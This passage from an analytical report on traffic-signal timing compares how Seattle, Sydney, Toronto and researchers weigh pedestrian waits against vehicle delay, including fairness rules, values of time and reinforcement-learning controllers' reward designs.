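| Bus travel time, northbound, 3–7pm | 167 s | 132 s | −21% |
| Pedestrian delay | not measured | not measured | |

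Measuring every approach was better than measuring only the main road, because it showed that drivers gained overall. But three days under each type of control is a short test, especially for buses, which ran faster in six of the ten combinations of direction and time of day and slower in the other four. The city suggests that buses did not benefit as cars did because the time they spent at stops varied. That is plausible, but the same variation would make the faster bus times as doubtful as the slower ones.

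The city calculated that adaptive control would bring benefits worth 29 times its cost over five years and 37 times over ten. It counted only people in cars and trucks, who saved about 251 hours a day. Including pedestrians would probably not have made the project a poor investment. If people on foot made 30,000 crossings a day along the route and each crossing took 5 seconds longer, they would lose about 42 hours a day, a sixth of the time saved by people in vehicles. This figure is hypothetical because the city did not find out whether pedestrians' waits had grown or shrunk.

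The final report says the prediction about pedestrian delay could not be tested "in any meaningful way" because all the signals in the area now had automatic walk signals. This reasoning is wrong because an automatic signal guarantees pedestrians a turn in every cycle, but their wait still depends on the cycle's length. If adaptive control lengthened the cycle from 90 seconds to 110, the average wait for a 7-second walk signal would rise from 38 seconds to 48. Staff extracted cycle times from the city's monitoring software for the evaluation, so they could have made a reasonable estimate of pedestrian delay.

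The project also tried to respond to crowds at 15th Avenue NE and NE 43rd Street, beside a light rail station. Cameras counted pedestrians for five minutes, and the system used the count to decide how often to stop all traffic for them over the next five. A crowd from a train might well have crossed before the timings changed. The test didn't get far enough to show whether this happened, because the controller couldn't handle all the systems connected to it and often put the signals into flashing mode.

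Despite this failure, the report's summary says that automatic signals "were shown" to give more consistent crossings and fewer safety conflicts than detecting pedestrians, although the same report lists pedestrian-vehicle conflicts among the things the city could not measure. SDOT's *University District Transportation Technology & Safety Improvements* (2025) credits the crowd pilot with influencing the citywide preference for automatic signals. The pilot may have strengthened that preference, but the city had been converting junctions since 2020, three years before it first tested the cameras' accuracy.

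In 2017, SDOT said it needed push buttons because it could not otherwise detect pedestrians. By 2025 it had cameras that could detect them, but the city chose automatic walk signals, which need no detection. A lack of sensors had therefore never prevented the city from using automatic signals on Mercer Street.

### Sydney's 90-second cycle

Sydney's change was simpler, because engineers only had to lower the maximum cycle in SCATS. On 7 January 2018, Transport for NSW reduced the longest cycle in the core of the city centre from 110 seconds to 90, according to *Green Lights More Often*, an account by the campaign group Better Streets.

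Jake Coppinger, a Better Streets campaigner, obtained the agency's documents through a freedom-of-information request. Better Streets reports that over three months of monitoring, pedestrian waits fell by at least 18% at every measured site and by up to 40% on some streets. The pedestrian-wait formula predicts a 20% fall, from 49 seconds to 39, if every cycle has a 6-second walk signal. It predicts an 18% fall, the same as the smallest reported reduction, if the walk signal shrinks in proportion to the cycle.

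This agreement makes the figures believable, but it could also mean that the agency calculated some of the waits from the signal timings instead of timing people on the street. The 40% reductions need a further explanation. Lengthening a 6-second walk signal to about 17 seconds while shortening the cycle would produce a reduction that large, and so would giving pedestrians two turns per cycle at some crossings.

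Sydney could shorten pedestrians' waits substantially, and the effect on drivers should have been small unless its junctions were close to capacity. With 12 seconds of lost time per cycle, usable green makes up 89% of a 110-second cycle and 87% of a 90-second one. At the two-street crossroads used earlier, Webster's formula predicts that the shorter cycle would reduce drivers' average delay by about 2 seconds with 630 vehicles an hour in each lane, and increase it by 3 or 4 seconds with 720.

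Buses ran at the same speed or faster on most of the streets monitored, which implies that they ran slower on at least one. In one case, they arrived about 3.6 minutes earlier. Notes from the eighth week include the comment "Network worked well" for both peaks.

### How strong is the evidence from Sydney?

Other sources confirm the change itself. The motoring organisation NRMA described it in *Look up* (2019), years before Better Streets published its account. *Look up* gives the same date and three-month monitoring period, and reports that engineers adjusted the times on certain streets and that waits became shorter with minimal impact on congestion. A motorists' group has little reason to play down harm to drivers, but NRMA was relying on what the agency told it in correspondence.

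The size of the effects is less certain. Better Streets was campaigning for shorter cycles, and its summary does not include the agency's method for measuring waits or a comparison with streets where the cycle stayed the same. Traffic in Sydney is also unusually light in early January, during the summer holidays, so bus times from the first weeks could look good for reasons unrelated to the signals.

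The favourable notes from the eighth week, in early March, are more useful than similar ones from January would have been, because the holidays were over. Better Streets takes them as a sign of "traffic evaporation", meaning that some people had stopped driving. The notes can't establish that, because they record observers' impressions of the traffic, and the engineers' adjustments could equally explain any improvement. Traffic counts from before and after the change, inside and outside the centre, would help to separate these explanations.

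Pedestrians still had long waits afterwards. Matan and Mitchell (2025), in *Reallocating Street Space for People Walking and Cycling*, cite research at nine city-centre junctions in 2019 that found average waits about 70% longer than people had been shown to accept. They say people will usually wait 30 seconds. If that was the acceptable wait used in the research, the average was about 51 seconds. That is well above the 39 seconds predicted for a 90-second cycle, so some junctions may have had longer cycles, or people may have missed the walk signal because nobody pressed the button in time.

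Some people also kept crossing on red. In April and May 2019, NRMA observed 26,390 pedestrians at three junctions in the city centre and one in Parramatta, and 11% crossed illegally. People using phones or headphones, NRMA's main concern, crossed illegally slightly less often (9%) than everyone else (12%). NRMA had no comparable survey from before the cycle change, so its figures can't show whether shorter waits improved compliance. But Matan and Mitchell report that at 20 locations in the city, the share of people who crossed against the signals rose steeply with the length of the red and flashing periods.

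### Who could extend the change?

The City of Sydney, the council for central Sydney, wanted 90-second cycles throughout its area, including in neighbourhoods like Glebe and Surry Hills. In September 2018, councillors voted unanimously for measures to reduce pedestrian delay, and the lord mayor, Clover Moore, wrote to the state's roads minister. The Canberra Times' *Two minutes too long before crossing push to shorten pedestrian wait* reported her argument that more than 100,000 people a day walked along one part of George Street, and that the government would be widening roads if they were drivers. In the same article, Harold Scruby of the Pedestrian Council of Australia said that 92% of road users in the centre were pedestrians and 6% were motorists.

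Even with these numbers, the council had no authority over the signals, which the state government controls. When the newspaper asked the minister's office about the request, a spokesman declined to comment because the letter had not arrived. Nearly seven years later, according to Better Streets, the state had still not extended the scheme beyond the city centre.

In March 2020, Transport for NSW introduced automatic walk signals around the clock in part of central Sydney so that people would not have to touch the buttons during the COVID-19 pandemic. It later fitted plastic covers over the buttons. In December 2022 it began removing the covers and limiting automatic operation to the daytime, so pedestrians now have to press the button at night. Transport for NSW's *Automated pedestrian crossings in the Sydney CBD* attributes the change to less noise for residents at night and more efficient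 junctions when few people are about.

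## How should one person's wait be weighed against another's?

Seattle and Sydney could shorten some pedestrian waits with little apparent delay to drivers. Once a city has made such easy improvements, an extra second of green for one group adds to another group's wait, and engineers need a rule for comparing the two groups' waits. There are six main candidates. In the formulas below, d is the delay to a vehicle, w is one person's wait, and v is the value an authority puts on an hour of that person's time.

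| Rule | What the controller has to do |
|---|---|
| Total vehicle delay | Minimise Σd over all vehicles |
| Total person delay | Minimise Σw over all people |
| Delay weighted by value of time | Minimise Σvw over all people |
| Cap on the longest wait | Keep every w at or below a limit W, then minimise one of the sums above |
| Equal waits | Make the average w the same for each group |
| Fixed ranking | Minimise Σw for the top-ranked group, then for the next group, and so on |

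### One junction under six rules

Counting people instead of vehicles can greatly change how much weight each road gets, as an invented junction shows. Each hour, the main road carries 900 cars and the side street carries 200, with an average of 1.3 people in each car. The side street also carries 20 buses with 40 people each, and 600 pedestrians cross the main road while the side street has a green light. The main road has 80% of the vehicles (900 of 1,120) but only 41% of the people (1,170 of 2,830).

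Each street has one lane in each direction, with traffic split evenly between the two directions, and each lane can discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour. The cycle lasts 90 seconds, including 12 seconds of lost time, so the two streets share 78 seconds of green. Pedestrians can set off at any point in the side street's green except the last 12 seconds, which they need to finish crossing. The walk signal lasts 7 seconds, so the side street's green has to last at least 19 seconds.

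If vehicles arrive evenly, their average delay is r² / 2C(1 − y), where r is the part of the cycle without a green, C is the cycle time, and y is the flow in a lane divided by its discharge rate. Pedestrians' waits follow the formula used earlier. The rules then give these results:

| Rule | Green for main road / side street | Average wait, main road | Average wait, side-street vehicles | Average wait, pedestrians | Total person delay per hour |
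|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle delay | 59 s / 19 s | 7 s | 30 s | 38 s | 17.5 hours |
| Value of time (New Zealand commuting values) | 56 s / 22 s | 9 s | 27 s | 36 s | 16.8 hours |
| Equal average waits for people on the main road and everyone else | 40 s / 38 s | 19 s | 16 s | 23 s | 14.5 hours |
| Vehicle delay with a 60-second cap | 36 s / 42 s | 22 s | 14 s | 20 s | 14.4 hours |
| Person delay | 34 s / 44 s | 23 s | 13 s | 19 s | 14.4 hours |
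| Pedestrians first, main road at most 90% saturated | 25 s / 53 s | 31 s | 8 s | 13 s | 14.8 hours |

With the same traffic, the side street's green ranges from 19 to 53 seconds depending on the rule. Webster's full formula, which allows for vehicles arriving in bunches, lowers the green under the person-delay rule from 44 seconds to about 38, still twice what the vehicle-delay rule gives.

### Counting vehicles or people

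Vehicle delay is the easiest of these quantities to measure, because wire loops already supply the data. Where nearly everyone travels by car, minimising vehicle delay also produces much the same timings as minimising delay summed over people. At the invented junction, though, it gives the side street the shortest green that still gives pedestrians time to cross. Balancing saturation between the streets, as SCATS does, gives it the same minimum green.

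When the signal timings minimize person delay instead of vehicle delay, people on the main road wait 16 seconds longer on average, people in side-street vehicles wait 17 seconds less, and pedestrians wait 20 seconds less. Total person delay falls by 18%, but total vehicle delay rises by 82%, so anyone who measured only vehicle delay would judge the change a serious failure.

The case for person delay is that a minute matters equally whoever loses it, but applying the rule requires knowing how many people are present. If each bus carried 10 people instead of 40, the preferred side-street green would fall from 44 seconds to 33. Some counts also leave people out, as Seattle's did when it added up time savings only for people in cars and trucks.

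A harder problem is that the signal affects how many pedestrians there are to count. In *Reducing pedestrian delay at traffic signals*, a study for New Zealand's transport agency, Vallyon and Turner (2011) warn that excessive waits can deter people from walking. A crossing with a two-minute wait may have few pedestrians partly because of the wait, and the low count would then justify keeping the wait that long.

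The transport engineers Eleni Christofa and Alexander Skabardonis turned the person-delay rule into person-based signal optimisation. A computer predicts when cars and buses will arrive, multiplies each vehicle's delay by the number of people aboard, and chooses the green times that give the lowest total. SCOOT needs a separate rule for when to give a bus priority, but this method counts buses and cars in the same total. If two buses approach from conflicting directions, the fuller one gets more weight. The original method counted only people in vehicles, so pedestrians affected the timings mainly through minimum green times.

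Vallyon and Turner included pedestrians when they modelled three junctions in Auckland, North Shore and Wellington between noon and 1:30pm. They assumed 1.3 people in every vehicle, which would undercount bus passengers. Average delay per person started at 36 to 52 seconds. Retiming the signals cut it by 10 to 13 seconds, and further changes to the phases brought the total reduction to between 14 and 21 seconds. Vehicle delay did not rise substantially.

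Some of this gain came from retiming the signals for lunchtime rather than from counting people. The existing timings suited rush-hour traffic, so almost any sensible change would have helped. The modelled junctions also ran independently of their neighbours, which would be harder to arrange on a coordinated main road at peak times.

### Putting a price on time

Some delays cost more than others. A repair crew waiting at a red light, for example, costs its employer money. Putting a price on an hour of delay lets officials compare time savings with construction costs. That price is often based on what travellers would pay to save time.

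The *Monetised benefits and costs manual*, the New Zealand transport agency's guide to appraising projects, gives two sets of dollar values for travel time. In the November 2024 edition, the "behavioural" value of an hour's commuting is NZ$30.90 for people in cars, $11.88 for pedestrians and cyclists, and $8.16 for seated bus passengers. Planners use these values to predict how people will travel. When they calculate a project's benefits, they use $19.53 an hour for every commuter.

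Under the behavioural values, a pedestrian's minute is worth 38% of a driver's, and the side street at the invented junction gets 22 seconds of green. An engineer could double that to 44 seconds just by switching to the equal values, which give the same result as the person-delay rule because multiplying everyone's wait by one price does not change which split is best.

The equal values seem the better basis for timing signals. What people would pay depends partly on what they can afford, so a signal that used behavioural values would tend to favour people with more money. Behavioural values are also assigned by mode of travel, so the same commuter's time is worth over 60% less when she walks than when she drives.

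In 1998, New Zealand valued an hour of non-work travel at $10.55 for a pedestrian and $7.00 for a driver, according to Vallyon and Turner. By 2008, the pedestrian's hour had fallen to $6.60 and the driver's had risen to $7.80. They note that researchers had done very little work on the value of pedestrians' time in New Zealand, so evidence about pedestrians probably doesn't explain the reversal. Most other places they reviewed valued pedestrians' time more highly than vehicle occupants' time, and some countries valued it two or three times as highly. Possible reasons include pedestrians' exposure to weather and exhaust fumes and a wish to encourage walking.

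The agency later moved to equal values of time. Bike Auckland welcomed the change in *Cyclist's time now to be worth as much as motorist's* because lower values had made projects for cyclists and bus passengers look less worthwhile. People's time is still not counted equally, however. NZTA adds as much as $16.65 an hour for commuters in heavy congestion, but its method for calculating the extra amount depends on vehicle traffic. It also counts a minute saved at a bus stop twice when a service becomes more frequent, but counts a minute saved at a pedestrian crossing only once.

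In its 2021 guideline, Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads compares values for work travel from three authorities:

| | New Zealand (older values) | New South Wales | Australian national guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car driver, per hour | NZ$23.85 | A$17.72 | A$14.99 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist, per hour | NZ$21.70 | none listed | A$14.99 |

The department concludes that these authorities value motorists' time more highly, but only New Zealand's superseded figures clearly support this. The national guidelines value both groups' time equally, but they also suggest mostly leaving travel time out of appraisals of walking and cycling projects, so the equal value may have little effect.

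Prices can also make claims about pedestrian delay look more precise than they are. The Queensland guideline cites a study for the City of Melbourne, which estimated that 10% longer waits at signals would cost the city centre A$2.1 billion a year. At A$14.99 an hour, that is equivalent to 140 million hours a year, or about 380,000 hours a day. Extra waiting could hardly add up to that much, so the estimate must depend mainly on assumed damage to the local economy from a less connected walking network.

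Authorities can also weight people by need. When City of Toronto staff study whether a road needs a new crossing, they count seniors, unassisted children and people with disabilities twice, according to *New Traffic Control Signals*. The extra weight makes sense because these people may find it harder to cross without one. But it made no difference at two sites on Ellesmere Road assessed in 2026, where the weighted eight-hour pedestrian counts were 31 and 17, far below the required 192 and 212. Staff recommended traffic signals at both sites anyway, because of the long distances between crossings, the nearby bus stops and the routes people wanted to walk.

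Toronto uses the double weight to decide where to install crossings, not how long people should wait at them. If a third of the 600 pedestrians at the invented junction counted double, and nobody in a vehicle did, the person-delay rule would raise the side street's green from 44 seconds to 47. The effect is modest because the double weight changes the total much less than counting pedestrians at all does.

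### Protecting the person who waits longest

A cap on waiting time protects even a lone pedestrian, whose wait would count for little in any sum of delays, and outsiders can check it with a stopwatch. At the invented junction, adding a 60-second cap to the vehicle-delay rule lengthens the side street's green from 19 seconds to 42 and makes total person delay almost as low as under the person-delay rule. A well-chosen constraint can make up for much of what a poor objective leaves out.

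A cap on waiting time is hard to set. Vallyon and Turner found that pedestrians' frustration grows disproportionately after 20 to 30 seconds, which suggests a low cap. But according to research cited in the Queensland guideline, pedestrians in Christchurch accepted a 38-second wait as reasonable, while those in Auckland accepted 90 seconds. Aucklanders thought delay was inevitable given the competition for road space. A cap based on what people will accept could therefore permit long waits in a city because it has accustomed people to them.

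A cap can also be impossible to meet. On the invented junction's 90-second cycle, no split brings everyone's longest wait below 57 seconds, because cutting the pedestrians' wait by a second adds a second to the main-road drivers' wait. A cap below 57 seconds would require a shorter cycle.

A gentler approach is to count long waits more heavily without forbidding them. In a controller for vehicles, Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, minimise

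Σ(w + αw²)

where w is each vehicle's wait and α sets how much extra weight long waits get. With α at 0.1, one 60-second wait costs 420 and two 30-second waits cost 240 between them, although the total time is the same. With α at zero, the formula reduces to total vehicle delay. Somebody still has to choose α, and a driver can't tell from it how long a red light might last.

### Making waits equal

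Equal waits are appealing because no group can complain of being treated worse than another. Equalising waits can also add little to total delay. At the invented junction, giving people on the main road the same average wait as everyone else adds only about ten person-minutes of delay per hour to the lowest possible total.

Researchers often measure equality with the Gini coefficient. It adds up the differences between every pair of waits and scales the result so that zero means everyone waits equally long:

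G = ΣΣ|wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2N² × average wait)

Here N is the number of people, and the sum covers every ordered pair. If one person waits 60 seconds and another doesn't wait at all, G is 0.5. Jain's fairness index, a measure from communication networks, is (Σw)² / (NΣw²). It ranges from 1/N to 1, with 1 meaning equal waits, and is also 0.5 for these two people.

Both measures can improve even when everyone waits longer. If the two people wait 70 and 10 seconds instead of 60 and 0, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.5 to about 0.38 and Jain's index rises to 0.64. Raeis and Leon-Garcia also warn that pursuing equal waits can reduce the number of vehicles a junction serves. Equality is therefore more useful as a check on a controller that minimises delay than as the only objective.

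### Ranking pedestrians first

A fixed ranking needs no prices or occupancy data, so nobody can use a lack of pedestrian counts to justify making pedestrians wait. It also makes a political choice visible. Under the policy that Transport for NSW adopted in January 2021, planners allocating road space are meant to consider walking first, then cycling, then public transport, freight and taxis, and then general traffic and parking.

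Taken literally, a ranking puts no limit on how much lower-ranked groups can lose. At the invented junction, switching from the person-delay split to the pedestrians-first split saves each pedestrian about 5 seconds but, allowing for bunching, adds about 32 seconds to the wait of each person on the main road. The main road also has nearly twice as many people as there are pedestrians. Only the separate limit on saturation stops the side street's green from growing further.

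Under the New South Wales policy, planners are meant to consider groups in order, which is much weaker than minimising pedestrians' delay whatever the effect on others. According to Better Streets' *How is the road user space allocation policy being implemented in NSW?*, the agency's own 2023 review found that even this had little force. Some staff did not know about the policy, others misunderstood it, and it played no part in the business cases and economic appraisals that planners use to seek funding. A policy can hardly put pedestrians first if the appraisal gives their time no value, and the Queensland comparison lists none for New South Wales.

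Amelia Thorpe's submission to a review of the state's Roads Act refers to a 2024 update of the policy and its procedure. But in July 2026, Bicycle NSW (2026) complained that the state's discussion paper on walking neither mentioned the policy nor clearly gave pedestrians priority over other road users. Bicycle NSW is a cycling group that wants the policy to have more influence, but its complaint is consistent with the review's finding that the ranking had not become part of ordinary planning.

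### Why Toronto's staff opposed an all-way crossing

A special phase for pedestrians does not always shorten their waits. In 2024, Toronto's council asked staff to study an all-way crossing at Yonge Street and Eglinton Avenue, where all vehicles would stop and people could cross in any direction, including diagonally. City policy supports such a crossing if a junction averages more than 3,000 pedestrians an hour over eight hours. Staff counts there ranged from about 3,900 to more than 5,000 an hour.

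City of Toronto staff nevertheless advised against it in *Feasibility on Pedestrian Priority Phase at Yonge Street and Eglinton Avenue* (2025). Their model predicted that the longest pedestrian wait would rise from about 46 seconds to 52 because the extra phase would lengthen the cycle. Drivers and cyclists would also wait longer. Staff expected no safety benefit, since bans on left and right turns already kept turning vehicles away from people on the crossings. They also said that people could reach the diagonally opposite corner faster by making two ordinary crossings under the existing signals, and that the new Eglinton Crosstown light rail station would let some passengers cross underground.

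This argument was reasonable, and staff were right to look beyond the pedestrian count. A large crowd is a reason to reduce waits, so it doesn't justify a change that increases them. Walk Toronto (2025), a pedestrian group, still asked councillors to reject the recommendation.

The staff analysis was also incomplete, because the longest wait can rise while the average falls. If the cycle grew from 90 seconds to 120, with one continuous walk signal in each cycle, the pedestrian-wait formula would give an average wait of about 12 seconds when the longest was 46, and about 11 seconds when the longest was 52. Staff didn't report average waits, cycle times, or what would happen if the pedestrian phase took time from vehicles' greens instead of lengthening the cycle. That option would shift more of the delay to people in vehicles, and judging whether it was worthwhile would require counting everyone.

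The council has since changed course. Councillor Josh Matlow's motion of 29 July 2026, *Pedestrian Safety Improvements Surrounding Yonge Street and Eglinton Avenue*, proposed that staff design the crossing for installation in 2027, subject to the budget, and retime nearby signals on Yonge Street. Matlow says in *Pedestrian Safety Improvements at Yonge and Eglinton* that the motion passed. He argues that the crossing will minimise pedestrian delay without slowing drivers, but the motion includes no new delay figures to counter the staff model. Retiming could achieve both aims if the existing signals waste enough green time. The motion requires staff to report on the crossing's effectiveness in early 2028, and that report would be much more useful if it included average waits for pedestrians, bus passengers and drivers.

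### Adding fairness to SCOOT and SCATS

The most direct attempt to build fairness into established systems is FairSCOSCA, which Riehl and colleagues tested in simulation. The exact workings of SCOOT and SCATS are commercial secrets, so the researchers built a simplified controller, SCOSCA, from published descriptions. They then made two changes to it and tested each separately.

One change takes account of waiting time when dividing the green. The ordinary controller gives extra green to the phase with the highest degree of saturation. The modified controller makes the extra green proportional to

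α × (difference in saturation) − (1 − α) × (e^N − 1)

N is the largest total vehicle waiting time on any opposing approach, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between traffic load and waiting. The exponential term makes long waits count for far more than short ones. The penalty may rise too abruptly, because if N is in seconds, a total wait of 10 seconds gives a penalty of about 22,000, while differences in saturation are usually below 1. As published, the formula also lets waiting on opposing approaches stop the busiest phase's green from growing, but never shortens that green.

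The other change helps drivers who have just missed a green. If a vehicle reaches a red light early in another street's phase and would have to wait longer than a set limit, the controller ends that phase a few seconds early and gives the time to the waiting street. The other street gets those seconds back in the next cycle. A junction can do this at most once per cycle, and not in consecutive cycles.

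Riehl and colleagues simulated an afternoon peak at five junctions on Schorndorfer Strasse in Esslingen, Germany, 20 times for each controller. They used four measures, each based on a different idea of fairness:

| Idea of fairness | Measure | SCOSCA | With waiting time | With early changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Gini coefficient of delays | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.496 |
| Rawlsian | Longest delay | 878 s | 852 s | 808 s |
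| Utilitarian | Total travel time | 326 hours | 314 hours | 331 hours |
| Harsanyian | Average delay | 127 s | 114 s | 129 s |

The Rawlsian measure is named after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged inequalities by how they affect the worst-off. But Rawls was concerned with people's prospects in life, and the driver with the longest delay on one afternoon may be well off in every other way. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who did not know what position they would occupy should choose the highest average well-being. For a fixed set of trips, minimising average delay is the same as minimising total delay, so the utilitarian and Harsanyian measures capture largely the same thing.

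Counting waiting time improved all four measures, but mostly by making traffic flow better. Average delay fell by 10%, while the Gini coefficient fell by only 2%. The longest delay fell by 26 seconds, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 323 seconds between runs of the ordinary controller. Early changes reduced inequality slightly more and left average delay almost unchanged.

The separate results for main and side roads cast doubt on the headline figures. In one table, counting waiting time raises average delay from 135 seconds to 143 for vehicles from the main road, and from 141 to 144 for those from side roads. The overall average could not have fallen from 127 seconds to 114 while both of these rose, unless many vehicles belonged to neither group or the mix of traffic changed greatly. Another table gives median delays, which fell from 115 seconds to 98 on the main road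 and from 138 to 129 on the side roads. Both groups gained, but the gap between them widened, which counts against Riehl and colleagues' claim that this version reduced discrimination against side roads.

The study also partly supports the existing systems, because the ordinary controller had much lower and more equal delays than fixed timings. The researchers attribute this to the controller's use of saturation, which falls when a phase gets more green time and so limits how far the controller can favour one road. But the fixed plan served 39% fewer vehicles and averaged 325 seconds of delay. It was evidently overloaded, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the ordinary controller is fair.

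All four measures cover only vehicles, not pedestrians, and they give a full bus no more weight than a car, although the simulation includes 11 bus routes. Riehl and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore how people travel, and they suggest adding priority for public transport, walking and cycling in later work.

Because of this omission, a Rawlsian measure can miss the person it is meant to protect. At the invented junction, minimising the longest vehicle delay would give each street 39 seconds of green. No driver would wait more than 51 seconds, but a pedestrian could wait 63 seconds.

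## What do learning controllers do with the reward they are given?

SCOOT and SCATS follow procedures that engineers wrote. In reinforcement learning, a newer approach, engineers specify an objective, called the reward, and the controller works out its own procedure by trial and error. Most researchers who have applied it to groups of traffic signals have rewarded controllers only for moving vehicles. When researchers have included pedestrians, the pedestrians have either waited 15 seconds on average or hardly ever got a walk signal, depending on details of the reward.

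### State, action and reward

Engineers have to define three things for a learning controller. The state is the set of measurements it receives, such as which lanes have vehicles and which phase is green. The actions are its choices, such as keeping the current green or switching to another phase. The reward is a score it receives after each action, for example minus the number of waiting vehicles.

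Training usually happens in a simulator, because an untrained controller acts more or less at random. After each action, the simulator computes how the traffic moves, and the learning program adjusts its estimate of how much reward that action tends to bring in that state. In many systems, a neural network stores these estimates because there are too many possible states to list. After hundreds of simulated hours, the controller picks the action with the highest estimate.

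The estimates include later rewards, but the further away a reward is, the less it counts:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after that, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward ten decisions later counts for 90% of its value if γ is 0.99, but only 11% if γ is 0.8. A low discount factor can work against pedestrians, because stopping the traffic reduces the reward immediately, while the benefit of an empty kerb comes some seconds later.

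An engineer can change a weight in SCOOT's performance index, and the system will use the new weight in its next calculation. A trained controller no longer uses its reward while it runs the signals, so changing a weight in the reward normally means retraining the controller.

### Who is in the reward?

*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 papers on learning controllers for several signals at once. Only two of the rewards covered any way of travelling besides driving. One combined pedestrians' waiting time with several measures of vehicle traffic, and the other counted delayed travellers in cars, on public transport and on foot. Twelve papers based the reward on the length of vehicle queues alone.

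Zhang, Nassir and Haghani (2026), in *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control*, give almost the same figure, two out of 45. This is hardly independent confirmation, because the same research group compiled both lists and they are nearly identical. The lists also leave out work on single junctions, where some researchers had included pedestrians years earlier. Still, it is clear enough that most of this research has kept the priorities of SCOOT's original index while replacing the method.

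### Thirty rewards for one junction in Manchester

*Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton, 2020) is the most thorough comparison of rewards. It simulates a real crossroads in Greater Manchester, using three and a half months of data from cameras there to set the traffic levels. It notes that researchers often left pedestrians out as unimportant or postponed them to future work, partly because including them makes learning harder.

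The controller could give green to the north–south road, the east–west road or all four pedestrian crossings together. Once a phase had lasted its minimum time, the controller decided every 0.6 seconds whether to keep it or change. It also had to respect clearance times, but greens had no maximum length.

They tested 30 rewards, all with the same structure:

R = aRᵥ + bRₚ, where a + b = 1

Rᵥ is a score for vehicles and Rₚ is a score for pedestrians. The scores were based on queues, waiting time, delay, average speed or throughput (the number of vehicles and people that got through). Some rewards had three versions, which put 50%, 80% or 95% of the weight on pedestrians. For each reward, the researchers trained ten copies of the controller on 1,500 simulated half-hours and tested the best copy 100 times at each of three traffic levels. The results therefore come from the best of ten training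 runs, and a typical run might do worse.

| Reward or controller | Vehicle wait, normal traffic | Pedestrian wait, normal traffic | Vehicle wait, peak | Pedestrian wait, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, equal weights | 6 s | 850 s | 9 s | 850 s |
| Delay, 80% on pedestrians | 8 s | 47 s | 12 s | 79 s |
| Delay, 95% on pedestrians | 8 s | 26 s | 11 s | 30 s |
| Waiting time, equal weights | 8 s | 41 s | 15 s | 110 s |
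| Waiting time, 95% on pedestrians | 8 s | 19 s | 17 s | 19 s |
| Throughput, equal weights | 19 s | 24 s | 35 s | 26 s |
| Throughput, 95% on pedestrians | 26 s | 101 s | 56 s | 131 s |
| Queue length | 8 s | 16 s | 11 s | 18 s |
| Average speed, scaled by demand | 8 s | 15 s | 11 s | 16 s |
| Conventional vehicle-actuated control | 11 s | 38 s | 19 s | 52 s |

The 850-second waits indicate that pedestrians almost never got to cross. Each test lasted 30 minutes, so if people arrived steadily and nobody got a walk signal, their average wait by the end would be 15 minutes, or 900 seconds. A longer test would have produced a longer average. In return, drivers in normal traffic waited about 1.5 seconds less than they did with 95% of the weight on pedestrians.

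### Why equal weights did not mean equal treatment

Equal weights would treat people equally only if the two scores measured the same thing on the same scale. The vehicle score in the delay reward added up the delay of every vehicle in view, but for pedestrians the sensors could detect only whether anybody was waiting.

Suppose twenty cars have each lost 10 seconds, while twenty people have stood at a crossing for a minute. The vehicle score is 200. If the crowd registers as one person, the pedestrian score is 60, although the people have lost 1,200 seconds between them. If the two scores are weighted equally, the controller would count the drivers' delay as more than three times the pedestrians' delay.

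A 95% weight on pedestrians makes each second of the pedestrian score count as much as 19 seconds of the vehicle score (0.95 divided by 0.05). But if 19 people are waiting and the sensor registers only one, each of them gets the same weight as one vehicle. An 80% weight does the same for a group of four. The same setting could therefore favour someone crossing alone but give each person in a large enough crowd less weight than a vehicle.

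The controller also received only the last 12 seconds of measurements, including whether somebody had pressed the button, so it couldn't distinguish a person who had waited 15 seconds from one who had waited 15 minutes. Rewards based on accumulated delay therefore depended on information it didn't have. In a related explanation, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton suggest that the queue and speed rewards succeeded because both describe the junction at a single moment and do not grow with time.

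Raising the pedestrian weight didn't always help pedestrians. With the throughput reward, raising the weight from 50% to 95% lengthened their average wait in normal traffic from 24 seconds to 101. A throughput reward counts each person once, when they cross, however long they waited, so a higher weight doesn't directly reward the controller for serving people sooner. This doesn't fully explain the much longer waits, and the researchers conclude only that a weight's effect depends on the reward formula it is part of.

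### Which rewards worked best?

Rewards based on average speed gave the lowest waits for vehicles and pedestrians combined, closely followed by rewards based on queue length. In peak traffic, the speed reward in the table cut the average vehicle wait by 42% and the average pedestrian wait by 70% compared with conventional vehicle-actuated control. Its weights also needed no adjustment, because its formula divides speeds by the maximum speed and pedestrian waits by a chosen maximum, which keeps both scores between 0 and 1. Choosing the maximum wait is still a value judgement, because a lower maximum makes the pedestrian score rise sooner.

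The paper appears to contain two errors. As printed, the formula for the speed reward adds the pedestrian score instead of subtracting it, which would reward the controller for keeping people waiting. This is probably a misprint, because pedestrians waited only about 15 seconds. The results printed for one speed reward in very heavy traffic are also identical to those for conventional control in normal traffic, which looks like a copying mistake. Neither error changes the overall ranking, since other versions of the speed reward also did well.

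Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton write that some of their controllers had since run the signals at the real junction, but they give no results from it. Such results would be valuable, especially because Cabrejas Egea was affiliated with Vivacity Labs, which makes the junction's cameras.

### Eight signals on a campus road

In more recent work, both pedestrians and drivers have gained. Poudel, Wang and colleagues trained one controller for eight signals on Craver Road, which runs through a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina (*Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). One signal is at a junction and the other seven are at crossings between junctions. The researchers estimated 2,223 pedestrians an hour from Wi-Fi logs and 202 vehicles an hour from 21 minutes of video.

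| Average wait | Pedestrians, normal demand | Vehicles, normal demand | Pedestrians, double demand | Vehicles, double demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time signals | 5.9 s | 31.3 s | 6.0 s | 42.6 s |
| Learned control | 2.1 s | 20.8 s | 2.0 s | 20.5 s |
| No signals at the seven crossings | 2.1 s | 20.7 s | 2.2 s | 25.9 s |

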